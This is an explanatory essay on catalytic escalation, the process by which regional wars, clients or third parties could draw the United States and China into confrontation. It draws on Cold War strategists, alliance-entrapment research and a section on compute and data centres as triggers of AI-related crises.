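# Catalytic escalation: how regional crises could draw the United States and China into confrontation

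## What catalytic escalation means

Catalytic escalation is the process by which a crisis involving a smaller state or a non-state group draws two great powers into direct confrontation. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off or speeds up a reaction between other substances. Here the great powers are the substances that react, and the catalyst is a third party, such as a militia, a terrorist group, or a state with a quarrel of its own. The most important pair of great powers today is the United States and China. If the process ends in fighting between the great powers, the result is a catalytic war. Catalytic escalation can also stop well short of fighting, as when two powers put their forces on alert against each other over someone else's war and then stand down.

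The concept was originally narrower. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, that the main Cold War worry was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a major exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. Herman Kahn, the American strategist who wrote on the hazards of the arms race in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), counted this among the ways a nuclear war could begin. Johnson, in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology has made it easier for a third party to start such a war deliberately. But a third party can also draw great powers into confrontation without intending to, and the wider term, catalytic escalation, covers those cases as well.

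The chemical metaphor fits only in part. A catalyst survives the reaction, as a third party might if it provoked a war between others and watched from a safe distance. The comparison fails for a state that is losing a war and calls for help, since much of the fighting will happen on its soil. The metaphor fits better in that a catalyst works only on substances that can already react, and a third party cannot easily make two powers fight if they have no quarrel. Any account of a catalytic crisis therefore has to explain the rivalry between the two powers as well as the event that triggered it.

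### The four links

The process has four links. Below, "patron" means a great power that arms or protects a smaller state, and "client" means that smaller state.

1. A regional trigger: a third party attacks a neighbour, comes under attack, or stages an incident.
2. One patron becomes involved, with weapons, intelligence, warships or troops.
3. The other patron responds, and by now it is responding to its rival's move as much as to the original quarrel.
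4. The two powers confront each other directly, with threats, alerts, or attacks on each other's forces, territory or networks.

The chain can break at any point. In 1991 the United States went to war with Iraq, which had bought Soviet arms for decades, but Moscow stayed out, so the chain stopped at the second link. In Korea all four links held. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and an American-led United Nations force drove the invaders out and pushed on into the North. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, describes what followed. Beijing tried to signal that it would enter the war, but too subtly for Washington to understand. It then sent its army across the border in late 1950, and two more years of attrition followed.

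Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, put nearly the same chain into a formula. They multiply four quantities:

rate of regional conflicts × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

Involvement here means that great powers back opposing sides, so the formula combines the second and third links. The paper calls the product the probability of great-power war *given* a regional conflict. This label is slightly off, because a probability that assumes a conflict should leave out the rate at which conflicts occur. With that rate included, the product is an expected number of great-power wars over some period.

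To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that ten regional wars break out in a decade, that great powers back opposing sides in 40% of them, that 20% of those produce real pressure towards a clash, and that diplomacy defuses 90% of the threatened clashes. The expected number of great-power wars is 10 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.08 a decade, roughly one in 125 years. If diplomacy succeeded 80% of the time instead, that number would double. When diplomacy almost always works, a small drop in its success rate raises the risk more than a comparable change in any other factor.

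It is hard to estimate the real values from the historical record. Kempkey and colleagues count dozens of proxy conflicts in the Cold War and no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They take this as a sign that the risk was continuously high and the superpowers managed it well, though sometimes only just. But a low risk would also have produced no direct war, so the count alone is not enough to choose between the two explanations. Their other evidence of danger, such as false alarms and failed deterrent commitments, gives their reading some support but does not measure how often a proxy war came near a superpower clash. They judge that AI is "somewhat likely" to make this path to great-power war more probable, but acknowledge that the increase may be small.

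They also treat Korea as the closest call, one that ended in an armistice "rather than great-power conflict". That is right for Washington and Moscow, but American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea for more than two years, so the United States and China have already had at least one such war. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because China had no nuclear weapons then and was far weaker than it is now.

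### Four routes to the same place

Third parties can set the chain going in different ways, and what they want from it differs too.

The Cold War theorists had in mind a third party that tricks the great powers into conflict with a false flag, an act disguised so that someone else takes the blame. For example, a separatist group could wipe the control systems of a Chinese port with software built to look American. Johnson's essay describes a "double-sided" version, in which the culprit attacks both powers and convinces each that the other did it. The plot fails if investigators can identify the culprit, a task known as attribution, before leaders act.

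A client can also deliberately put pressure on its patron. Political scientist Vipin Narang described to MIT News a "catalytic posture," in which a regional power keeps a small number of nuclear weapons mainly to make a superpower, usually the United States, intervene on its behalf. He says Israel took this posture in the 1970s and Pakistan in the late 1980s. For example, a besieged state whose request for an airlift Washington has refused might move its warheads into the open, where American satellites will see them. The client wants rescue, not a war between superpowers, and may be counting on its patron to prevent one. The danger lies in how the rival interprets the patron's sudden intervention. Narang's term covers only states with nuclear weapons, but a client without them can apply similar pressure by threatening to collapse or to widen the war.

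An alliance commitment can draw a state into a crisis even when nobody is pressing it to intervene. Alliance scholars call it entrapment when a state is pulled into an ally's conflict over interests it does not share. Suppose two patrol boats collide off a disputed reef and eleven sailors from a small American ally drown. Washington would have to choose between a naval response and breaking its treaty commitment. Kempkey and colleagues see the most acute real case in the South China Sea, where Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal could trigger the mutual defence treaty between the United States and the Philippines. The chain of escalation there is shorter than usual because China is a party to the dispute from the start.

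In the last route, a regional war damages the people or property of a great power, and its government feels bound to respond. This can happen without a plot or a treaty. For example, a rocket meant for a ministry might hit the data centre next door, which a Chinese company runs, and kill six of its engineers. If the rocket came from an American client and had American parts in it, Beijing would immediately have a grievance against Washington. Whether such a strike is deliberate or accidental, the damage gives the great power an interest in the war that it may not have had before. This is the route to escalation that most obviously involves compute.

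Real crises mix pressure, deception and damage. For instance, a client that wants its patron's help has a strong incentive to exaggerate an attack on the patron's citizens, which would combine all three.

### What it is not

Morgan and his colleagues at RAND define escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. They classify it by mechanism, meaning whether the side that crossed the threshold intended to. Whether escalation is catalytic depends instead on who started the process, so one event can fall under both schemes.

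Accidental war starts with a technical fault or a human error and doesn't require a third party. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, finds no known case of an accidental war, though accidents have widened wars already under way. RAND gives the example of 24 August 1940, when German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. A third party's crisis can make such errors more dangerous, because a false alarm is harder to dismiss while fleets are moving, but the cause of the error is still a machine or an operator.

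In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but fails to foresee that its rival will see the act as a grave step. The United Nations advance in Korea is the standard example, though scholars still disagree about which step brought China into the war. Historians long assumed that China entered because United Nations troops neared the Yalu River on its border, but later work with Chinese records, which RAND cites, suggests that crossing the 38th parallel was already enough. Korea was therefore inadvertent on Washington's part and catalytic in its origin. These kinds of escalation have different remedies. Better equipment and stricter procedures reduce accidents, and clearer warnings between rivals reduce inadvertent escalation. Neither does much about a third party that knows which step would provoke a rival and wants someone to take it.

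A proxy war that stays limited starts the way catalytic escalation does, with great powers arming opposite sides, but their own forces do not fight each other. The patron is often using the client, whereas in catalytic escalation the client or another third party drives the escalation. Kempkey and colleagues note that patrons choose proxies partly to avoid a direct clash, since they can deny their role. On their reading, Russia pursued its aims in the Donbas region of Ukraine through proxies from 2014 to 2022 without a confrontation with NATO, and escalation came when Moscow abandoned that method and invaded. Loose control lets a patron disown what its client has done, but it also lets the client start something the patron did not want.

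### A hard case

Suppose the patron moves first, and the United States bombs a country that buys Chinese weapons. An American client, an old enemy of that country, then attacks it too, and China sends warships. Did the client catalyse the escalation?

The natural test is to ask what would have happened without the client's attack. If China would have sent the warships over the American bombing alone, the client merely joined an existing great-power crisis, and the escalation was not catalytic. But suppose China had only protested while the Americans bombed missile sites, and sent the warships only when the client seized a port full of Chinese workers. In that case the client's act ended China's tolerance of the war, and the escalation is catalytic from that point, even though a great power attacked first.

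The same test applies to a state under attack. During the American-led air campaign of 1991, Iraq tried to escalate its way out of a losing position by firing ballistic missiles at Israel, which was not fighting. RAND judges the attempt a failure because Israel stayed out and the coalition refused to rush into a ground war. Had those missiles drawn another great power into the war, Iraq would have been the catalyst, even though it was under American bombardment when it launched them. The test's weakness is that it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Leaders rarely record what they would have done, and they have reasons to blame a client for their own decisions. In many cases the answer will be a matter of degree.

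### Compute and AI confrontation

Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. Few firms can design these chips, a single company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and a large data centre takes a year or more to build. Governments expect strong AI to matter for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons as well as for the economy, and much the same hardware serves all of these. For this reason, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, though the rules have changed over time. Allied compute is hardware that a great power owns, supplies or depends on but that stands on the territory of an ally or partner. Its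 location can put it within range of regional enemies that could not reach a data centre in Virginia.

An AI confrontation is a direct crisis between the United States and China in which AI systems or compute are the cause, the target or the means of retaliation. A crisis is direct if at least one of the two governments uses or threatens force against the other, moves its military against it, or launches a destructive attack on its networks. A crisis would qualify if a Chinese-made autonomous drone killed American sailors and the United States held China responsible. It would also qualify if the United States threatened China over a missile strike on an American data centre abroad, or if either country responded to a clash at sea by sabotaging the other's AI facilities.

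A trade dispute over chips, however bitter, does not count as catalytic escalation. Export bans, tariffs, smuggling prosecutions and Chinese limits on the sale of rare metals are economic pressure, which two governments can keep up for years without either preparing to fight. A regional war in which both armies use AI to choose targets does not count either, as long as the great powers avoid confronting each other. But if Washington cut off all chip sales to China during a naval standoff and Beijing replied by putting its missile forces on alert, the cut-off would be retaliation within a military crisis, and the crisis would count.

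An AI confrontation can also arise without a third party. If Chinese agents sabotaged a data centre on American soil on Beijing's orders, the crisis would be grave but not catalytic.

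## Cold War arguments about third parties starting a superpower war

In February 1960 France exploded its first atomic bomb and became the fourth nuclear power, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. American strategists were already asking what would happen if many more states followed. They called this the Nth country problem, where N is the unknown number of the next country to build a bomb. One of their fears was catalytic war in its narrow, original sense, in which a third country deliberately starts a war between the superpowers.

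### The Nth country problem

The issue of Daedalus that carried Kahn's article also included one on the smaller powers by Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. Doty drew on a 1958 study in which a group of scientists identified twenty non-nuclear countries, including France, that could build a bomb on their own. Twelve could start a successful programme in the near future, and eight more soon afterwards. The list also included Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia, China and India. Doty expected at least six other countries to be ready within a decade.

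Part of his case against the spread of nuclear weapons was statistical. The more governments can fire them, the greater the chance that one will. If each smaller nuclear power had a 0.2% chance every year of trying to provoke a superpower war, the chance of at least one attempt in a decade would be about 4% with two such powers, as in 1960, and about 33% with twenty. The 0.2% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that all the states decide independently and are equally tempted, although a state about to be overrun would be more tempted than Britain.

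Doty also feared that as weapons spread, "the attacked might not even know the attacker". He considered whether a small state could use a modest arsenal to ensure that American forces joined a crisis, an idea close to what Narang later called a catalytic posture. Doty thought it unreasonable to expect this to work, but he considered the risk that someone would try destabilising in itself. He argued mainly against the French claim that France needed its own bomb because no ally would risk nuclear destruction for another. He wrote that if every country reasoned this way, a fatal exchange between the superpowers would almost certainly follow.

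Events have not tested that forecast, because nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than the list suggested. Of the twenty countries, only France, China and India have them today. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also have them. The 1958 study measured technical ability, which turned out to be a poor predictor of which governments would want a bomb.

The Australian political scientist Arthur Lee Burns had already examined how a third nuclear power might cause such a war in his Princeton monograph *The Rationale of Catalytic War* (1959). According to the bibliography in *Daedalus*, he concluded that a catalytic war caused by "double deception" would be notably less likely if the rivals had access to each other's warning systems. "Double deception" probably means the "double-sided" plot that Johnson describes.

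Shared warning data would help the superpowers recognize an attack by a third state. Suppose a third state fires one missile at the United States and another at the Soviet Union. Each government sees a missile approaching and suspects its rival. If Washington could also read the Soviet radars, it would see Moscow tracking a missile that Washington knew it had not fired. Moscow could make the same discovery, and each would have strong evidence that someone else was responsible. Shared data would not help against a bomb hidden in a cargo ship, which no radar would pick up. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not doctored its data, and would have to reveal the gaps in its own coverage to a possible attacker.

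In another 1959 paper, Burns distinguished between full membership of the nuclear club, the capacity to dominate a region and the capacity to trigger a war. A state might therefore be able to trigger a superpower war long before it could fight one. Kobe (1962) discussed the subject in *A theory of catalytic war*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

### Ambitious and desperate nations

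Kahn listed five ways in which a war between the superpowers could start, roughly in the order of how likely he thought them:

1. Accident, such as a false alarm, a mechanical failure or an unauthorised act.
2. The "rationality of irrationality", in which each side commits itself to standing firm, as in a game of chicken, and neither gives way.
3. Calculation, in which a government decides that war is the least bad of its choices.
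4. Escalation, in which a limited crisis grows in violence or scope.
5. Catalytic war.

Kahn acknowledged that the order was his own estimate. He put accident at the top only because he thought the other routes were even less likely. He wrote that it would be hard to convince him that the chance of accidental war was more than 1 in 10 a year, though he thought even 1 in 100 would be too high to live with indefinitely. He gave no figure for catalytic war.

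Kahn also admitted that his categories overlap. The overlap matters most for the last category, because a third party can start a superpower war only through one of the other routes, such as causing a false alarm or starting a small war that grows. Some of the risk that Kahn assigned to accident and escalation might therefore begin with a third party, so his ranking does not show that third parties matter least.

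Kahn described two kinds of catalytic war. In the usual version, an ambitious nation that ranks third, fourth or fifth in the world arranges for the top two to destroy each other so that it can move up two places. Kahn found this implausible because the risks to the plotter would be so great that he could hardly believe a government would decide on such a plot and carry it out. He gave more weight to a technical reason for doubt, that the superpowers would probably adopt slow-reacting forces with many stops on the way to all-out war. He still thought a plot was possible if a state tried hard enough and was capable enough.

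Kahn considered the desperate nation, a state with a problem that it thinks only a war can solve, much more likely and more important. He imagined India losing a war to China and concluding that any method of getting the United States to strike China and Russia was as good as any other. He also imagined a hard-pressed China telling Moscow that it would attack the United States the next day, and that the Soviets might as well join in because the Americans would undoubtedly hit them in return. This threat could work without deception if Soviet leaders believed that Washington would not distinguish between its two communist enemies.

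Kahn conceded that his examples seemed somewhat implausible as he told them. But India did lose a border war to China two years later, and Prime Minister Nehru asked President Kennedy for American fighter squadrons to defend Indian cities. China declared a ceasefire almost at once, so Washington never had to decide whether to fight. Nehru was asking for protection, not trying to provoke an attack on China and Russia. The episode supports Kahn's view that desperate states look for a great power to rescue them, but it does not show that they will try to start a nuclear war.

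He then suggested a broader definition, under which a war is catalytic if a nation uses military or diplomatic power to draw in larger nations or widen a conflict. By that definition, he wrote, the First World War was a catalytic war that Serbia and Austria set off. It was also a war of haste, because the side that mobilised first was likely to win. When Russia mobilised to defend itself, Germany felt it had to mobilise too.

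### Time and identification

Whether investigators can expose a plot before leaders act depends first on how long leaders can afford to wait.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that accidents do not cause wars, because somebody has to decide to fight. He illustrated this with Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which a bomb falls on Naples and another, of unknown origin, on Tel Aviv. Britain and the United States make threatening gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against Russia. By the time the story opens, officials in Australia think the man who ordered the retaliation was wrong.

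After an unexplained explosion, a leader would decide to strike within minutes, on bad information, only if waiting were dangerous. Schelling reasoned that if striking an hour later is no worse, the leader can wait for better evidence. The danger of such an explosion therefore depends on how much each side expects to gain by striking first.

Kahn's article shows how large that gain could be. He supposed that American bombers were at about fifty home bases and that the Soviet Union secretly acquired 300 missiles, enough to aim six at each base. If each missile had an even chance of working, the chance that a given base would survive was (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Kahn thought there was a better than even chance that no base would survive. The exact figure, (63/64)⁵⁰, is about 45%, which is slightly below even but still dangerously high. A government whose forces are this vulnerable cannot spend a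 day working out whose bomb has exploded, as it could if its missiles were hidden in submarines.

Schelling argued that a powerful force suited to striking first may help deter a rival in calm times, but in a crisis it gives the rival a reason to attack before that force is used. A superpower that builds such weapons also makes it easier for a third party to provoke a war, because its rival has less time to investigate. Kahn's forecast of slow-reacting forces was only partly right. Both superpowers put missiles on submarines, as the strategists hoped, but they also kept the option of launching land-based missiles on warning of an attack, which leaves leaders only minutes to decide.

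In 1960, the culprit also seemed unlikely to stay hidden. Only four countries had nuclear weapons, so an unexplained explosion would have left few suspects. Laboratories could examine the fallout for clues, just as American scientists had used airborne debris to detect the first Soviet test in 1949. But this analysis takes days, so the argument from identification, too, depends on forces secure enough to let a government wait.

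Identifying the attacker may not be enough to clear the country that armed it. In Shute's novel, Russian-made aircraft from Egypt bomb Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. A great power that arms its clients might face the same suspicion and find it hard to prove that it had not approved the attack.

### A model of the plotter's choice

A simple inequality brings these arguments together. Let p be the chance that a plot succeeds in starting the war. Let G be what the third party gains from success, after subtracting the damage that the war does to it. If the plot fails, let d be the chance that investigators identify the culprit and L the loss that it then suffers. The plot pays if

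p × G > (1 − p) × d × L

Suppose that G is 100 and L is 50, in arbitrary units. The table gives the result for four invented cases.

| Situation | p | d | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the plot pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators often find the culprit | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 23.75 | No |
| Investigators rarely find the culprit | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 | Barely |
| Same, but the superpowers' forces can wait | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.90 | No |
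| Superpowers on a hair trigger | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25 | 18.75 | Yes |

If the plot has a 5 percent chance of starting a superpower war, the plotter breaks even when the chance of being identified is about 10.5 percent. Any higher chance of identification is enough to deter the plotter. Secure forces and shared warning make war less likely, and good investigators make identification more likely. If the superpowers are ready to fire within minutes, a 50 percent chance of being caught is not enough to deter the plot.

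The model leaves out a great deal. For most countries G would be negative, because a nuclear war between the superpowers would bring fallout and ruin their trade. No value of p or d would then make the plot worthwhile. Kahn raised this strong objection to the scenario of an ambitious nation starting such a war.

The model also assumes a safe alternative worth zero, which a desperate state does not have. If its enemies are about to overrun it, it will soon lose most of what anyone could threaten to take. Suppose rescue would be worth 40 to this state and punishment would add only 2 to the losses it already faces. With p still at 0.05, the expected gain from acting is 2, while the expected loss is 1.9 even if discovery is certain. The state therefore has no need to hide, and better investigators would not stop it.

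The calculation also changes for a client that wants only an airlift or a fleet offshore, since its patron is far more likely to grant that than to start a nuclear war. Suppose the chance of success is 0.4, help is worth 20, and an angry patron can impose a loss of 10 if the attempt fails. The client acts openly, so d is 1. Its expected gain is 8 and its expected loss is 6, so it benefits on balance from applying pressure. The client has no reason to give full weight to the risk that the rival will respond.

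A terrorist group may have no territory to punish, which makes L small. Investigators may also blame an innocent state, and a plotter might rely on that. A plotter that badly overrates its chances may go ahead with a plot that is not worth the risk. The model does not cover a third party that draws in the superpowers unintentionally, because such a party never makes the calculation.

### Limited wars and the superpowers' own conduct

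The MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, complained that strategists concentrated on surprise attack and treated accidental war, catalytic war and escalation as afterthoughts. He thought that escalation from limited wars was "by all odds, the most important case". He argued that neither superpower could strike the other without suffering unacceptable damage in return, so neither was likely to do so unless it felt in overwhelming danger, which would happen only during a smaller struggle.

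Pool argued that wars tend to escalate until the losing side would be even worse off if it went one step further. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb Chinese airfields in Manchuria, although doing so might have won the war. Pool argued that Washington held back because the Soviet Union would not have accepted its allies' defeat and might have bombed American bases in Japan. He saw such a response as a sober military calculation, not an outburst of anger.

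Pool thought the same logic applied to Laos, where a civil war was drawing in outside powers as he wrote. American troops could have shifted the war against the communist rebels, but only if China stayed out, and he expected China to come in. The communist side also had reasons for restraint. Pool believed that the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh was terrified of Chinese troops establishing themselves in his country on their way to Laos, and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not want Chinese power to expand. Both sides therefore preferred a settlement, in which the communists had the advantage.

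The rule becomes less reassuring once Pool allows for error. Leaders act on what they believe about the balance of forces, and both sides may believe that they are losing. A government may also escalate because it expects its opponent to do so and wants to move first. For this reason, Pool favoured slow-reacting missiles that could survive an attack. He also wanted stronger American conventional forces, because a country that can only surrender or use nuclear weapons frightens its enemies into striking early.

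Pool's argument counts only against catalytic war in the narrow sense. Korea and Laos were both regional wars in which local parties had their own aims, so the danger he describes is often catalytic escalation. His rule also assumes that whoever decides on the next step will suffer the consequences, which need not be true of a client. A client that is losing may gain from a wider war while its patron suffers most of the harm. But Ho's fear of Chinese troops shows that a client can also have reason to avoid a wider war, since it may lose some of its independence by accepting a patron's help.

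He also noted that no war since 1945 had involved the forces of both superpowers at once. Soviet pilots had in fact fought American pilots over Korea, but both governments kept it quiet. Their silence fits his theory, since publicity would have made it harder for either to stop.

Schelling thought that a government could deliberately use the danger. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, also published in 1960, he described the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state may not be believed if it threatens to start a nuclear war on purpose, but it can credibly take a step that might lead to one through events that nobody fully controls. He counted accidents, flaws in decision-making and third-party influence among the sources of this uncertainty. A patron that arms a reckless client can therefore frighten its rival without an explicit threat. The method works only if the danger is real, so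 it will sometimes go wrong.

In *The Nuclear Seduction*, Schwartz and Derber (1989) argued that the danger of nuclear war during the Cold War came mainly from the nuclear powers' reckless conduct in Third World conflicts. They thought the arms race had had little to do with it since at least the mid-1960s. They also argued that leaders had repeatedly gone ahead with actions they knew could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. One relevant case is the American nuclear alert during the 1973 Middle East war.

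They reviewed past crises and interviewed several dozen American nuclear planners, as well as former senior officials. They judged the United States the more reckless superpower. That comparison is less well supported than their claim that both took risks, because they had much better access to American officials than to Soviet ones, and Soviet archives were still closed.

In the preface to the 1992 paperback, Schwartz and Derber also objected that Western governments' talk about proliferation blames states that have no nuclear weapons, when the main danger comes from those that do. They pointed out that the United States had given a great deal of aid to Israel and Pakistan while both were developing their arsenals. Doty would have answered that new nuclear powers add new dangers, and Schwartz and Derber partly agreed. They acknowledged that some Third World states might prove more reckless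 than the existing nuclear powers because, like Kahn's desperate nation, they faced conventional threats to their survival.

It is still disputed whether the patrons would have run the same risks without their clients. If they chose those risks for their own ends, shared warning and slow-reacting forces would not have removed the danger, because those measures guard against deception, and a leader who sends a fleet into someone else's war does so knowingly. The remedy would be for governments to stay out of such wars, or for their citizens to make them stay out. If clients forced their patrons into those risks, it would make more sense to limit what patrons promise them.

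## Statistical and comparative studies of allies drawing in great powers

Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied whether clients push their patrons into wars or patrons enter for their own reasons. They first theorized about what allies fear from each other, and later searched the record of armed disputes for cases in which an alliance was the deciding factor.

### Abandonment and entrapment

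*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes a trade-off that every member of an alliance faces between abandonment, in which an ally leaves or fails to help when it should, and entrapment, in which an ally pulls it into a war. Steps that reduce one danger tend to increase the other. A government that backs its ally firmly gives it less reason to leave, but the ally may then take more risks. A government that keeps its distance is harder to pull into a war, but its ally may start looking for another protector.

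Glenn Snyder pointed out that a patron deters its client's rival by threatening to fight, and can restrain the client by threatening not to fight for it. An explicit promise works better on the rival, while an ambiguous one gives the patron more influence over the client. The client and the rival may each learn what the patron has told the other, so it is hard to send both messages. In 1914 Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had to discourage Germany without provoking it, while also restraining France and Russia without losing their support. He eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether an earlier and clearer stand would have prevented the war.

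Glenn Snyder thought the trade-off was milder in the Cold War because the United States could defend itself without any one European ally and the West Europeans had no other protector. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, argue that a weak ally can still fear both dangers at once. Their evidence is South Korea's conduct in three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. South Korea had reason to fear that its patron would start a war on the peninsula. It used consultations with Washington, appeals to other governments and offers to Pyongyang to calm the crises, while taking care to look loyal. A client whose territory would be the battlefield may therefore restrain its patron.

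### Chain-ganging

Some allies cannot stay out of each other's wars because they need each other to survive. Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, called this chain-ganging, after chained prisoners who are all dragged down if one falls off a cliff. Their main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. If Russia had destroyed Austria-Hungary, Germany would have stood alone between France and Russia. Germany could not credibly threaten to stay out of an Austrian war, so it had little power to stop one.

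The theorist Kenneth Waltz had already argued that a world of several roughly equal great powers produces both this error and the opposite one, buck-passing, in which each power waits for another to stop an aggressor. Christensen and Snyder asked why the first error came before the First World War and the second before the Second. They attributed the difference to leaders' beliefs about attack and defence. When leaders expect conquest to be quick, they fear that an ally may fall before help arrives, so they join at once and in full strength. When they think defence is strong, they can wait and leave the fighting to others. European leaders thought attack had the advantage before 1914 and defence had it in the 1930s, and both times nearly the opposite was true.

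Germany's Schlieffen Plan, which reflected the belief in attack, could spread a local war. It required Germany to knock out France before turning on Russia, so a war over the Balkans would begin with an invasion of Western Europe. France, meanwhile, resolved to strengthen its alliance with Russia at all costs after Russia gave it only lukewarm support in a 1911 crisis over Morocco. In 1912 the French leader Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador, "if Russia goes to war, France will also". Some French officials preferred a war to start in the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to fight.

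That preference makes it doubtful that anyone dragged France into the war. Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, argued that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that it did not cause the outbreak of the First World War. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had never tried to explain why wars begin, only why European wars spread across the continent. If they are right, the theory is still useful here, since catalytic escalation also starts with a local quarrel that has its own causes.

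Waltz held that two superpowers avoid both chain-ganging and buck-passing because neither needs a small ally to survive. Christensen and Snyder accepted this but conceded that Cold War leaders sometimes overreacted anyway, which they attributed to misperception and domestic politics. Today the United States depends on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips. Losing that supply would not threaten American survival, so this is a weaker reason to fight than Germany had in 1914, but Washington could not replace the supply within a year or two. The theory suggests that the danger would be greatest if American leaders thought China could take the island in days, because they would have to act at once or not at all. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies the same theory to the region and expects American allies to lose room to hedge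 between Washington and Beijing.

### Counting American disputes

Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) is the best-known attempt to measure how strongly allies draw great powers into conflict. It examines all 188 militarised disputes involving the United States from 1948, the year of its first peacetime alliance, to 2010. A militarised dispute is a case in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

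He then looked for signs that an alliance had drawn the United States in by putting the country's reputation at stake, by leading its officials to adopt an ally's interests as their own, or by provoking enemies and emboldening allies. Because he was looking for entanglement, in which an alliance pulls a state into a conflict against its national interest, he did not count disputes in which Washington had backed an ally for self-interested reasons.

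Only 18 of the 188 disputes, just under 10%, showed any evidence that allies had drawn the United States in. They belonged to five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these episodes, Beckley found the evidence mixed, because Washington had other motives or limited its support. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven more in which the United States broke a commitment or stopped an ally from attacking someone else. Peh and colleagues describe how Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed Washington during the 1954–55 Taiwan Strait crisis to make the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan withdraw from islands just off the mainland.

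Beckley attributed the low number to how the United States manages its alliances. It writes loopholes into treaties and avoids commitments that become too burdensome. It has so many allies that their demands often cancel out, and it uses explicit promises to deter enemies and restrain allies. In a talk at Harvard's Belfer Center, he added that a superpower can break its word with relatively few consequences. When the United States did fight unwise wars, he thought the main cause was what the political scientist Richard Betts calls self-entrapment, in which American leaders define the national interest too broadly and exaggerate foreign threats.

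Tongfi Kim had reached a similar view in *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011). He used "entrapment" more narrowly than usual, for cases in which an ally's own aggressive conduct drags a state into war. If an ally suffers an unprovoked attack and the United States fights only because of the treaty, that is entanglement. If the ally shelled its neighbour first, confident of American protection, it is also entrapment. Kim argued that strong states can usually prevent or refuse entrapment, and that they worry about it more than about abandonment mainly because they have little reason to fear abandonment.

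In *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) review the research and report that scholars have not identified any war that the United States entered to defend a partner made reckless by US protection. This is the best evidence against the fear that a client will deliberately lead its patron into a war. It does not cover cases in which a client obtains more limited help, such as an airlift or a naval deployment.

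### Which cases count

Priebe and colleagues nonetheless found that entanglement contributed to American involvement in the Korean War, Vietnam, Libya and two conflicts in the Taiwan Strait. Beckley's data end before Libya but include Korea, which he had coded as free of entanglement.

Jennifer Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, traced the disagreement to Beckley's definition of entanglement. Leaders may come to treat an alliance, and their reputation for honouring it, as a national interest in itself. The definition excludes a war fought for that reputation because the war looks self-interested. In Vietnam, American planners argued that they had to fight to keep the trust of Japan and NATO, although the NATO allies wanted them to stay out. Beckley classed this as self-entrapment, but Lind argued that it is exactly the kind of entanglement that critics of alliances warn about.

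Both descriptions fit because they answer different questions. Lind has a strong point if the question is whether the United States would have fought in Vietnam without its alliances. But the episode is evidence against the idea that an ally can make the United States fight, since its NATO allies did not want it to fight there.

Lind also objected that Beckley closely examined only the 18 disputes that looked suspicious. She looked at some of the other 170 and found that American officials had worried about their credibility with allies before entering the Korean War and during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. She acknowledged that this does not prove alliances decided those cases, but it makes 10% look more like a minimum than an estimate.

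The percentage also counts a brief show of naval force the same as a war. Korea and Vietnam account for more than nine in ten American military deaths in wars since 1948. Lind quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who remarked that Vietnam is a pretty big exception to an otherwise robust finding.

Beckley's data leave out cases in which an ally went to war and the United States stayed out, because there was no American dispute to record. Those cases would be his best evidence for the power of loopholes. The data also hide some risk, because he asked about formal alliance commitments and many American clients have no defence treaty. Armbruster and Friedman, writing for Defense Priorities, an institute that favours fewer American commitments abroad, call these states quasi-allies and argue that uncertainty about American obligations to them is itself a danger. Taiwan has been in this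 position since the United States ended its defence treaty with the island in 1980, but Beckley did include the crisis of 1995–96.

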